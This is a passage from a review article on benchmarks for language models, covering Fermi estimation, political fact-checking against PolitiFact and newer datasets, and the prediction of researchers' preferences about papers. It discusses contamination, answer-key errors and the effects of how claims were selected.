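For thirty answers, the effective sample size is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.10. More answers would barely increase it, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is also about 1.10. An effective sample size of 1.10 reduces the variance of the error by about 9%. The 1.7% figure is smaller because it is based on the average size of the errors, each capped at five orders of magnitude.

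Combining different models helped only a little because they tended to make similar mistakes. On measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of the same models working separately, but it did not significantly beat the best of the five. Letting copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but almost none of the shared error.

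One cause of the shared error is that the models estimate too close to the middle of the range. All 15 overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. This pattern explained a median of 17% of the shared variance, so most of that variance has other causes, such as common gaps in knowledge or badly written questions.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In one experiment, when models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them, the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models were choosing the wrong factors, and that multiplying several bad guesses can produce a larger error than making a single guess. This also suggests that decomposing each problem before answering wouldn't necessarily have helped these models.

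### How much the answer key matters

When the models' estimates agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged a question if the middle half of the estimates lay within one order of magnitude of each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions (5.5%). They could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were too vague to have a definite answer.

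Removing the flagged questions reduced the typical error only slightly, from 1.86 orders of magnitude to 1.78, so faulty answer keys don't explain the poor results of small models. If the audit found most of the faulty keys, they can't explain much of the frontier model's shortfall either, because a perfect solver that scored zero on 5.5% of questions would average about 0.945, and the frontier model averaged 0.61.

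But the audit can detect only large errors on questions where the models agree. It would miss a question like the one about the school, where several answers are defensible and models give different ones. If the key and the model's answer both rest on reasonable assumptions but differ by a factor of five, the model loses 0.23 points. An excellent estimator could score well below 1 on a benchmark full of such questions.

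Well-defined calculations are a useful contrast to Fermi estimation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right with web search and other tools, and 92% without internet access. Since many of the problems rely on published formulas, the small difference suggests that the model had memorised much of the literature.

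This makes it unlikely that multiplication or long derivations hold the best models back on Fermi questions. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would do equally well on realFP, because the physics problems specify what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to choose good questions and turn them into concrete calculations before they have a problem with a checkable answer. A Fermi question tests a small part of this earlier work. For example, someone estimating how much water a school uses must decide what kind of school to consider and whether to include the sports fields.

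### Ranges that are too narrow

Ought cared as much about knowing when an answer is reliable as about getting it right. FermiEval tests whether models know when their answers are reliable by asking for a range that should contain the answer with a stated probability. Epstein and colleagues found that the 99% ranges given by small commercial models from 2024 and 2025 contained the answer only about 65% of the time. People are overconfident too, as the students' 80% ranges in Salikutluk and Jäkel's experiment showed.

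The models also barely responded to the requested confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the accepted answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if it had access to only part of the range of possibilities, so it ignores the extremes whatever confidence level is requested. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to test it.

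A model could be right every time by giving an enormous range, so the benchmark also penalises width. The penalty, called the Winkler score, is the width of the range plus 2/α times the distance by which the answer falls outside it. For a 99% range, α is 0.01, so each order of magnitude outside the range adds 200 points. If a model correctly estimates that it would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ pennies to cover Pennsylvania, but the answer key wrongly lists 10¹³, the penalty is 1 + 200 = 201. The penalty for a nearly useless range of 10⁸ to 10¹⁸ would be only 10.

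A few errors in the answer key can therefore have a large effect on this score. Nobody has published an audit of the Science Olympiad key, so it is hard to say how many of the misses were the models' own errors. Errors in the key alone probably couldn't account for a gap of 34 percentage points, though, unless the Science Olympiad key is far worse than realFP's.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges by measuring how far the answers to 500 other questions fell outside a model's ranges, then widening every new range by enough to cover 99% of those cases. Coverage rose to about 99%, and GPT-4o-mini's average penalty fell from 238 to 109. But the correction adds the same amount to every range, so it doesn't show which answers deserve more trust. The corrected ranges reflect only the model's average reliability, which is less than Ought wanted from a system that "knows what it knows".

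### Recall and look-up

The atmosphere problem is a good test for a student who has never seen it but a poor one for a language model, which may remember the atmosphere's mass from an encyclopedia or have read a worked solution. The realFP and Science Olympiad questions have been public for years, and their answers are also available, so later models may have seen both during training.

New questions avoid this problem, but they still depend on memorised facts. Sentinel (2026) asked a model what fraction of the Grand Canyon the world's annual production of concrete would fill. The project's solution starts with about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement a year, which is enough for nearly 12 billion cubic metres of concrete at about 350 kilograms of cement per cubic metre. The canyon's volume is 4.17 trillion cubic metres, so the concrete would fill about 0.28% of it.

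The model split the problem up sensibly. It estimated the canyon's volume from its length, width and depth, allowed for the sloping sides, and came very close to the official figure. But it put world concrete production at 4 to 5 billion tonnes a year, which is about right for cement and far too low for concrete. Its answer was therefore too low by a factor of about six. Its range of 0.01% to 0.1% didn't include the project's answer.

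The same reasoning would have earned nearly full marks if the model had remembered a different fact. Fermi estimation is supposed to depend on facts, since people also need them to start from. But a model can therefore score better by knowing more facts, without getting better at splitting up unfamiliar problems.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tried to make recall much harder. They took large datasets on health, company finances and salaries, used randomly chosen conditions to select groups, and asked models for averages within those groups. One question was about the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Probably no one had ever published that number, but the researchers could compute it from the data.

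They compared each estimate with one based on a few randomly chosen members of the group. This table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth:

| Subject | Against 5 random members | Against 30 random members |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 9% |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

The models' general knowledge was useful, but often no more so than a handful of observations. Larger samples probably helped little with company finances because a few companies raise enormous sums, so an average over thirty companies can still be far off. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Renda and colleagues calculated the answers from data, so that result is much less vulnerable to errors in the answer key than FermiEval's. All the models they tested are now well behind the best current models.

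Random conditions are better at preventing a model from recalling an answer than from looking it up. The American health data are public, so an agent with internet access could download them, select the right people and compute the average. Doing this would take useful skill, but it would not test the agent's ability to estimate.

### Fermi estimation as a test of general ability

Fermi questions are easy to produce in unlimited numbers, but a large supply is much less useful for testing a model on unfamiliar problems unless people keep inventing new types of question. Alongside realFP, Kalyan and colleagues generated 10,000 questions from 12 templates, such as how many of one object fit inside another. After training on these, T5 scored 0.84 on new questions from the same templates but only 0.13 on realFP, lower than the score for always answering 1,000. Inventing new types of question takes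 work, and so does finding reliable sources for the answers.

Numerical answers are easier to score, and to score objectively, than essays graded by experts, but a correct number doesn't show how the model got it. T5's "10 stations in Europe" would pass any of the thresholds above, while the Grand Canyon estimate, with much better reasoning, would fail the stricter one. Scoring the steps as well would help, but Kalyan and colleagues considered this beyond automatic methods for open questions, because there are many valid ways to split the same quantity. Language models might now be able to judge the steps, though they would need to be free of the blind spots that Fortuna and Bertalanič found across models.

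The best argument for Fermi estimation as a test is that it combines several abilities. A good estimator has to understand the question, break it into useful parts, know or guess their values, and do the arithmetic. If a system repeatedly fails on clear questions with reliable answers, that is good evidence that it lacks at least one of these abilities. Success is harder to interpret, because great strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A model that has memorised the area of every country and the weight of every common object rarely needs a clever way to break up the question, and a model that can look everything up needs one even less.

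Even a perfect set of Fermi questions would leave much of general ability untested. Each question takes a few minutes and ends with a single number. The solver doesn't have to carry out a plan over weeks, learn from its mistakes or persuade anyone. A high score on new and varied questions would be good evidence of broad factual knowledge and some skill in applying it. But models have improved by remembering more than any person can, which has weakened the argument that only a generally intelligent system could score highly.

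## Benchmark tests: language models on political fact-checking

The verdict on a political claim, such as "half true", depends partly on judgment, whereas a Fermi question has a numerical answer against which anyone can measure an estimate's error. Many tests of language models on political fact-checking take their verdicts from PolitiFact, the American organisation whose ratings the slow-judgment project also used. PolitiFact rates claims True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire, its label for false claims that are also ridiculous.

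### Checking one claim

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's claim that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each". PolitiFact rated the claim True.

A checker first has to work out what the claim means. A three-day shutdown began in January 2018 and a five-week one in December, and Jacobs presumably meant the longer one. "Cost our economy" could refer to lost output or to the government's own extra expenses. Choosing between these readings takes some knowledge of recent politics and of how people talk.

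The next step is to search for evidence. PolitiFact prefers government reports to news coverage of them, and its reporters also interview impartial experts. The evidence relevant to this claim includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the longer shutdown reduced output by about $11 billion, $3 billion of which the economy would never recover. The White House budget office estimated the loss from the 2013 shutdown at $2 billion to $6 billion. These figures are easy to find for someone who knows which agencies produce them.

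The checker then has to weigh the evidence. The White House was blaming its opponents for the 2013 shutdown, so it makes sense to compare its figure with those of private forecasters. The checker also has to decide whether to count output that the shutdown only delayed. Every reasonable choice here gives an answer in the billions, but on other claims a choice like this can change the verdict. This step requires some knowledge of economics and a sense of who has a reason to exaggerate.

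The last step is to choose a label. A True statement is accurate and leaves out nothing significant, while a Mostly True statement is accurate but needs clarification. An editor who thought it significant that the economy recovered most of the loss could have argued for Mostly True. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the PolitiFact reporter suggests a rating, then three editors discuss it and vote, and two votes decide. Among other things, they ask how PolitiFact has handled similar statements before, which they call its "jurisprudence". Someone who understood the economics perfectly but didn't know these precedents could still choose the wrong label.

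### Early datasets and models

The first large datasets tested only parts of this process. LIAR, which William Yang Wang published in 2017, has about 12,800 short statements from PolitiFact, each with one of six labels, but no evidence. Wang's best neural network matched the label 27% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 21%. The network received information about the speaker, such as party and past record, so it could improve its score without checking the statement.

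FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, has about 185,000 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system has to find the sentences that support or refute each claim, or report that there aren't any. This tests the search for evidence, but only within Wikipedia and on claims that nobody made in earnest.

DeVerna and colleagues also review the first results from large language models. In 2023, Hoes, Altay and Bermeo found that GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when they merged the labels into true and false. On the full scale, it recognised 47% of the Mostly True claims but 10% of the True ones. In 2024, Quelle and Bovet found that adding a Google search improved the true-or-false verdicts, but accuracy on individual labels still ranged from 0% to 86%.

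### Fifteen models and six labels

DeVerna and colleagues ran a much larger test. They collected PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 of the claims. Each model was given the claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of the six labels or "not enough information".

The main score was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. For the label Mostly False, precision is the share of claims the model rated Mostly False that PolitiFact rated the same way, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's Mostly False claims that the model also rated Mostly False. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 78% recall on this label by using it far too often. Its precision was 17%, so its F1 for the label was only 0.27. In this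 sample, choosing labels at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.16, and always answering False would give about 0.08.

In one version of the test, the models relied on their own knowledge and, if they had it, web search. In another, they also received summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. These are the scores for ten of the setups:

| Model | Special ability | No summaries | Six summaries |
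|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extended reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Extended reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

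Without summaries or search, no standard model did much better than chance. Three of the four models that reasoned at length before answering beat comparable standard models, but only by 0.06 on average. The fourth, Google's, scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. We would expect this if the main problem was missing facts, since a model can't work out what a state spent on schools last year by reasoning alone.

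DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but GPT-4o's score almost tripled, while Google's models did slightly worse with search than without it. The Google models seem to have made little use of the web. Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to a source in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

The models could abstain to indicate that an answer would be unreliable, which mattered to Ought. DeVerna and colleagues counted an abstention as justified if the matching summary was missing from those the model received. By this standard, the models often answered when the summary was missing and abstained when they had it. But they abstained nearly twice as often on Pants on Fire claims, for which the matching summary was more often missing, so their abstentions weren't entirely arbitrary.

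### Finding the verdict instead of reaching it

The scores of about 0.9 are evidence of good retrieval and reading, but very little evidence of judgment, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so the models were nearly always given the correct label. They only had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy its label. The smallest Llama model could not do even this reliably.

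DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, rather than by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations. To do that, they would have had to remove both the verdict and the article's conclusion from each summary, leaving the models to weigh the evidence themselves.

Web search raises the same difficulty. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, or 72% of those with any link. It may also have read that article, or another organisation's fact-check, without linking to it. *Althea* (2026) tested several public tools on ten fact-checked claims. ChatGPT, using GPT-5, was right on all ten, but a list of ordinary Google results was enough to get eight right.

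Looking up a published fact-check is an excellent way to find out whether a claim is true, but it doesn't show that a model could have done the check itself.

### Newer models on newer claims

DeVerna and colleagues suggest that general progress in AI may not solve fact-checking. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so results from newer models can test this suggestion. Those tests should also use new claims, because better scores on old ones might only mean that the models had become better at finding old verdicts.

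*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark updated every quarter with claims that professional fact-checkers around the world have reviewed. The claims cover politics and other subjects, and many include images or videos. Rothermel and colleagues tested models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, later than any model's training data. They excluded web pages published after each claim, so the models could not look up the fact-check. The table shows how often the models were right when their answers were sorted into three groups: acceptable, not acceptable and not enough information.

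| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |

Newer general-purpose models did far better than GPT-4o on the same claims, which is good evidence against the pessimistic suggestion. The results also support the suspicion that GPT-4o had relied on published verdicts. With search, it matched PolitiFact's exact label on 77% of the old claims but scored only 60% on the new ones, even though it had half as many categories to choose from. The two tests differ in other ways, including the images and the search tools, so reliance on published verdicts may not explain the whole drop.

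Gemini 3 Flash was right on 81% of the claims without searching, which is surprising because they concerned events after its training. A likely explanation is that many of the false claims were implausible to anyone with broad background knowledge. The wording of the acceptable claims might also have helped. Fact-checkers publish so few favourable verdicts that Rothermel and colleagues balanced the benchmark by having language models write most of the acceptable claims, as corrections of false ones, and careful wording might have given these away. But without search, Gemini 3 Flash's squared error was more than six times as large on acceptable claims as on the others, so it probably wasn't recognising the corrections.

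Rothermel and colleagues are less impressed by the scores. They rate each claim from −1 to +1, so a completely reversed verdict has a squared error of 4. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean squared error of 0.18, the same as completely reversing one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. They consider 0.1, or one in 40, a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking.

### Contamination and hindsight

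Results on other recent claims were much worse. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 and tried to identify those that models could settle from memory. They asked each model to write a fact-check without searching, then measured how closely its evidence matched the evidence in the professional fact-checker's article. By this measure, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially contaminated, depending on the model. Macro F1 was up to 11 percentage points higher on these claims than on the rest.

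He and colleagues kept 154 claims that showed no sign of contamination for any of six models. With web search, the best accuracy on these was 64% and the best macro F1 was 0.56. The labels probably explain part of the gap between these results and the 90% on VeriTaS. About a fifth of the 154 claims had the verdict "not enough evidence", which is hard to predict because it depends on how far the fact-checker looked. He and colleagues also ran every model inside a fact-checking system called DEFAME, and Rothermel and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat worse in DEFAME than with a plain search tool.

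Removing every claim that a model can settle from memory may remove too much. One of the flagged claims was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022, so a model only had to remember the news. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. That claim was new, but a model could infer that he would be too young from his year of birth, 2006, and the minimum age of 30 for senators. He et al. count both as contamination because neither requires a search. In a test of general ability, though, the second answer deserves credit because the model has to apply known facts to a new case.

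Evidence that appears after a claim is made can also help a model unfairly. Facebook at first removed posts saying that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them from late May 2021, as the idea that the virus came from a laboratory gained serious attention. A checker who knows what happened later has an advantage over one who had to judge the claim when people first made it.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured this advantage on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from 2020 and earlier. Accuracy was 78.2% with only evidence from before the claim and 84.4% with later pages included. The paper attributes about half of the gain to hindsight and the rest to having more evidence.

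They also hid the names in each claim and had a model judge it without any evidence. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%, which they take as a sign that the names had helped it recall the outcomes. It is hard to conclude this from the drop alone, since nobody could check whether an unnamed country had developed a vaccine. But an older model that could not have learned the outcomes showed no such drop, which makes their explanation more convincing.

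### How the choice of claims affects the score

PolitiFact can't check everything politicians say, so it chooses the claims it considers most newsworthy and significant, according to a statement that Ballotpedia quotes. This selection makes true claims rare, which can distort test results.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The model scored how misleading each claim was, and a cutoff on the score divided the claims into true and false. PolitiFact had rated 91% of the claims False or Mostly False. GPT-5.4 correctly classed 90.8% of those as false and 65.7% of the True and Mostly True claims as true, for a macro F1 of 0.725.

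These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 88%, slightly below the 91% that calling every claim false would achieve. They also imply that only about 42% of the claims GPT-5.4 classed as true had a True or Mostly True rating. This share is low mainly because so few of the claims were true.

The public asks about a very different mix of claims. Users of the social network X can reply to a post to ask its chatbot, Grok, to check it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined such requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. If GPT-5.4 recognised true claims and false claims as well as before on a set with half of each, its accuracy would fall from 88% to 78%, but about 88% of the claims it classed as true would be true. The same skill can therefore look better or worse depending on who picked the claims and which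 measure a researcher reports.

PolitiFact's choices also make the speaker's party a useful predictor of the rating. *Zero Lies!* (2026), from NewsBusters, a conservative site that accuses PolitiFact of bias, counts the ratings of elected and appointed officials in the first quarter of 2026. PolitiFact rated 22 of 32 Republican claims Mostly False or worse, and none of the 11 Democratic claims. On these figures, a program that knew only the speaker's party could correctly predict whether a claim was rated Mostly False or worse for 33 of the 43 claims, or 77%.

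NewsBusters treats the difference as proof of bias. PolitiFact has long rejected that charge, including in Holan's reply to critics, *PolitiFact is not biased*. The counts can't settle the dispute, because PolitiFact might pick weaker Republican claims or judge them more harshly, or Republican officials might have made more false claims that quarter.

Thomas Renault and colleagues found in *@Grok Is This True?* that Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot, were also more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. But chatbots may have learned from fact-checkers' articles and can find them by searching, so their ratings are not independent of the fact-checkers' ratings. Whoever is right, a benchmark that includes the speaker's name, as DeVerna and colleagues' does, partly rewards models for knowing the speaker's party.

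### Wrong answers and disputed standards

When a model's verdict differs from PolitiFact's, the model may be wrong or may be applying a different but reasonable standard. One way to tell is to measure how often professional fact-checkers agree with each other.

Published figures for how often professional fact-checkers agree vary widely. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets whose replies linked to several professional fact-checks. On average, 97.9% of the fact-checks agreed with the majority verdict on whether the tweet was misleading. But when Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate 100 posts that people had asked chatbots about, the checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

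The difference probably comes from the posts. A claim that several organisations check is usually prominent and specific, and the links may sometimes lead to the same article. Posts that people ask a chatbot about can be vague, or mix facts with opinion. The hired checkers also seem to have had more than two ratings, which makes disagreement more likely.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with the human checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the work with a larger sample of 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. So a score of 58% on posts like these is no evidence that a model is worse than a professional. It doesn't prove equal skill either, because the fact-checkers might disagree mainly about borderline posts while the model also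 gets clear ones wrong.

On 13.6% of the posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. In nearly all of those cases, at least one of them was wrong by any reasonable standard, so differences in standards can't explain all of the chatbots' disagreements.

Smaller differences in rating often depend on convention. PolitiFact renamed its Barely True rating Mostly False after readers objected that the old name made falsehoods sound true. It also relabelled its earlier ratings, though the facts behind those claims had not changed (Selby, *Introducing Mostly False*). Under the definitions that DeVerna and colleagues gave the models, a Half True statement leaves out "important details", while a Mostly False one ignores "critical facts". Two careful people could easily disagree about which applies.

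A false statement is rated Pants on Fire rather than False if it is also ridiculous. Even with the summaries, GPT-4o Search found only 64% of the Pants on Fire ratings, compared with 98% of the False ones. Missing summaries explain part of this shortfall. Rating a ridiculous falsehood as merely False is hardly a failure of fact-checking, but macro F1 penalizes it as much as rating the statement True.

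The squared error that Rothermel and colleagues use is better in this respect, because it penalizes a reversed verdict much more than a near miss. Their results also suggest that most of the best models' mistakes are small. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 60.8% of claims when the scale had seven levels and 89.6% when it had three.

### What fact-checking can test

Political fact-checking provides a steady supply of new test problems and answers, which Fermi questions lack. Politicians make new claims every day on almost any subject, and professional fact-checkers publish verdicts without researchers having to ask. A researcher can record a model's verdict before the fact-check comes out, so the model can't have copied it.

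The task also covers a wide range of knowledge, and scores in the 2026 results rise as general-purpose models improve, which is some evidence that it measures more than a task-specific skill. But a much smaller model can also do well after specialized training. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to decide what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. They blocked fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim. The model's accuracy with search on AVeriTeC rose from 57.8% to 75.4%.

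GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 77.0% using its own search tool, which did not have the same restrictions. The small model was trained on other claims from AVeriTeC, so it may have learned how the dataset's labels work. But it also came within two percentage points of GPT-5.4 on three datasets it had not been trained on, covering recent news, climate and health. If specialised training can bring a small model this close to GPT-5.4, a high score on such benchmarks is weak evidence of general intelligence.

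The benchmarks also leave out much of what fact-checkers do. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they can settle with evidence they can get, and the models then only have to read and search. PolitiFact's reporters also interview experts, and its editors consider whether the speaker gave any evidence. To check Romney's claim about cutting government in Massachusetts, a reporter might ask the campaign for its figures, notice that they leave out part of the budget, and find a former official who can explain why. A system that could do all of this for any claim would have much more of the general ability Ought had in mind than one that chooses the right label from a list.

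## Benchmark tests: predicting what a researcher thinks of a paper

Unlike the truth of a political claim, the usefulness of a paper depends on the reader. Ought's team proposed predicting what individual researchers would think of papers, but they collected too few ratings in 2018 to try it. Most later studies have instead predicted conference decisions or citation counts, probably because these are public and individual opinions usually aren't.

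Suppose a paper describes a faster way to train image-recognition models. Alice, who proves theorems about learning algorithms, has no use for it. Conference reviewers accept it, but a better method appears six months later, so hardly anyone cites the paper. Experts who compare it with other work from the same year may still agree that it was an unusually good idea. Alice's preference, the reviewers' decision, the number of citations and the experts' shared judgment of merit are four different things to predict, and a system can predict one correctly and get the rest wrong.

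Reviewers' scores and later citations are only loosely related. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for papers at two large machine-learning conferences, and found a correlation of about 0.15 for ICLR and 0.1 or less for NeurIPS. The comparison could include only accepted papers, which narrows the range of scores and probably lowers the correlation. Even so, perfect citation predictions would be a poor guide to which accepted papers the reviewers had liked best.

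### One researcher's preference

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the original task, but with research proposals instead of finished papers. They asked seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals and say how confident they were. Each researcher made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it.

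A language model, GPT-5.5, first rates every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These ratings are the same whoever the researcher is. To predict a choice between proposals A and B, the system then calculates

U = Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ + Σ *α*ᵣ*φ*ᵣ

and predicts A if U is positive. Here *x*ₖ is A's rating on criterion *k* minus B's, and *w*ₖ is the weight that the researcher gives to that criterion. The other sum covers special cases that weights can't express. It adds *α*ᵣ for each rule *r* that applies to A and subtracts it for each rule that applies to B.

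Suppose paper A scores one point higher than paper B on novelty, one point lower on generality, and the same on everything else. If a researcher gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1, U is 2 − 1 = 1, so the system predicts that the researcher will prefer A. If the weights are swapped, U is −1 and the system predicts B.

The system starts with the same weights and rules for every researcher. It then adjusts the weights to fit each researcher's 15 choices, and adds a personal rule only if it improves predictions of choices left out of the fitting.

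The "hindsight" in the title refers to how the shared part of the system is trained. A teacher model is given information about what happened after a proposal, such as follow-up papers and citations, and uses it to correct the instructions that a student model follows. For example, if the student keeps giving high novelty ratings to proposals that merely claim to be novel, the teacher can add an instruction to require evidence. When the student makes a real prediction, it has only the information available at the time of the proposal.

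A prediction counts as correct only if the system picks the right proposal no matter which of the two is shown first. Choices the researchers made confidently count for more.

| Method | Score on the seven researchers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.5 with a written profile of the researcher | 0.481 |
| Best rival method | 0.642 |
| Shared weights and rules, nothing personal | 0.680 |
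| With personal weights | 0.679 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The full system did best, but nearly all of its success came from the part that is the same for everyone. Learning about the individual raised the score by 0.013, or roughly one more correct answer in 70 test choices. Fan and colleagues had trained the shared part to agree with a panel of language models, so the result suggests that these researchers mostly preferred what such a panel would have preferred.

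The low scores for GPT-5.5 on its own are harder to interpret. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of U, so the formula's answers are always consistent. A language model may change its answer when the order changes, and it then gets no credit for the pair. Some of the gap between 0.479 and 0.693 could therefore come from consistency rather than a better model of anyone's taste.

Still, individual tastes differ. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same pairs of proposals. A system that ignores who is choosing gets exactly one of each two opposed choices right, so it scores 50% on them. The version with personal rules predicted more of these choices correctly than the version with personal weights alone. This is the best evidence in the study that a system can learn what distinguishes one researcher from another, but it comes from only two people.

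With GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker language model, the system scored 0.538 before it had any of a researcher's choices, 0.648 after 13 and 0.613 after all 15. The gain is larger than with GPT-5.5, perhaps because the weaker model started out worse and the choices corrected its general mistakes.

Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers in four fields use the system to look for new projects. They compared its rankings with those of a language model that had the same history in its prompt, and scored each proposal from 0 if the researcher ignored it to 3 if they adopted it. Where the rankings disagreed, the system had a small advantage. Its choice scored 0.125 points higher on average and won 68% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The result depended on the researchers' own behaviour, and they did not know which method had suggested which proposal.

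### Simulated researchers and real ones

The sample has only seven researchers because their time is expensive, so many projects simulate researchers instead. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a large 2025 conference on language processing and found that only two included studies with the system's intended users.

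Researchers built an assistant that infers a user's research interests from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and then writes the report. To test it, they simulated users by grouping papers with the same first author and had a language model judge the results. Given a simulated user's profile, the judge preferred tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 91% of the time. Five real users of an early version liked tailored and generic suggestions about equally.

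The team then interviewed 21 computer-science researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the assistant. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints included nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. Profiles often used the wrong terms for a researcher's field, or presented something true of a few papers as typical of the researcher's work.

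Balepur and colleagues next tested whether language models could have predicted these complaints. Four models received the same papers and context as the researcher, along with six examples, and had to say whether the researcher would be satisfied. For every output that a researcher disliked, the test included two that the same person liked. None of the models did better than always answering "satisfied", which would be right two thirds of the time.

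The test was harder than ordinary use because one of the two liked outputs was always the closest match in style to the disliked one. The test also concerned profiles and reports, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict ratings of papers. But the models had to infer a person's reactions from papers that the person had chosen, which is a large part of Ought's task. Their failure is a good reason to distrust results from simulated users.

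Paper recommenders try to find the papers a person wants to read, but *PaperFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does not measure human preference directly, because its users and their choices were simulated. Each day for 50 days, a system had to choose 20 papers for each of 24 users from an average of about 415 new ones, then update its estimate of each user's interests based on what they read. Wang and colleagues say that the relevance labels are not human ground truth.

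On a 100-point measure of how well each list matched the hidden labels, PaperFlow scored 51 and the best rival 39. On agreement with the papers that simulated users then read, the scores were 71 and 34. The users could read only papers they had been shown, so this measure favoured PaperFlow if it made the lists they read from, as seems likely from the scores. People who compared anonymous lists also preferred PaperFlow's, by 66 points to 56. However, they were judging what would suit an imaginary researcher, so even this result is no evidence that the system can predict a real person's opinion.

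Most of the 415 papers are also far from any one user's subject, so a recommender can do well by ranking the right topics first. It rarely has to predict which of two papers on the same topic the user would find more useful.

### Acceptance and citations

Conference decisions provide far more data. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict from a paper alone whether a conference would accept it. They removed author names, acknowledgments and references, and used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would be right half the time.

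They took 25,000 papers from ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions, and about 83,000 machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. The arXiv labels are less reliable because they counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but did not appear in that conference's proceedings, even if it had never been submitted there.

| System | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on simple features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
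| GPT-5.5, page images | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page images | 65.1% | 68.5% |
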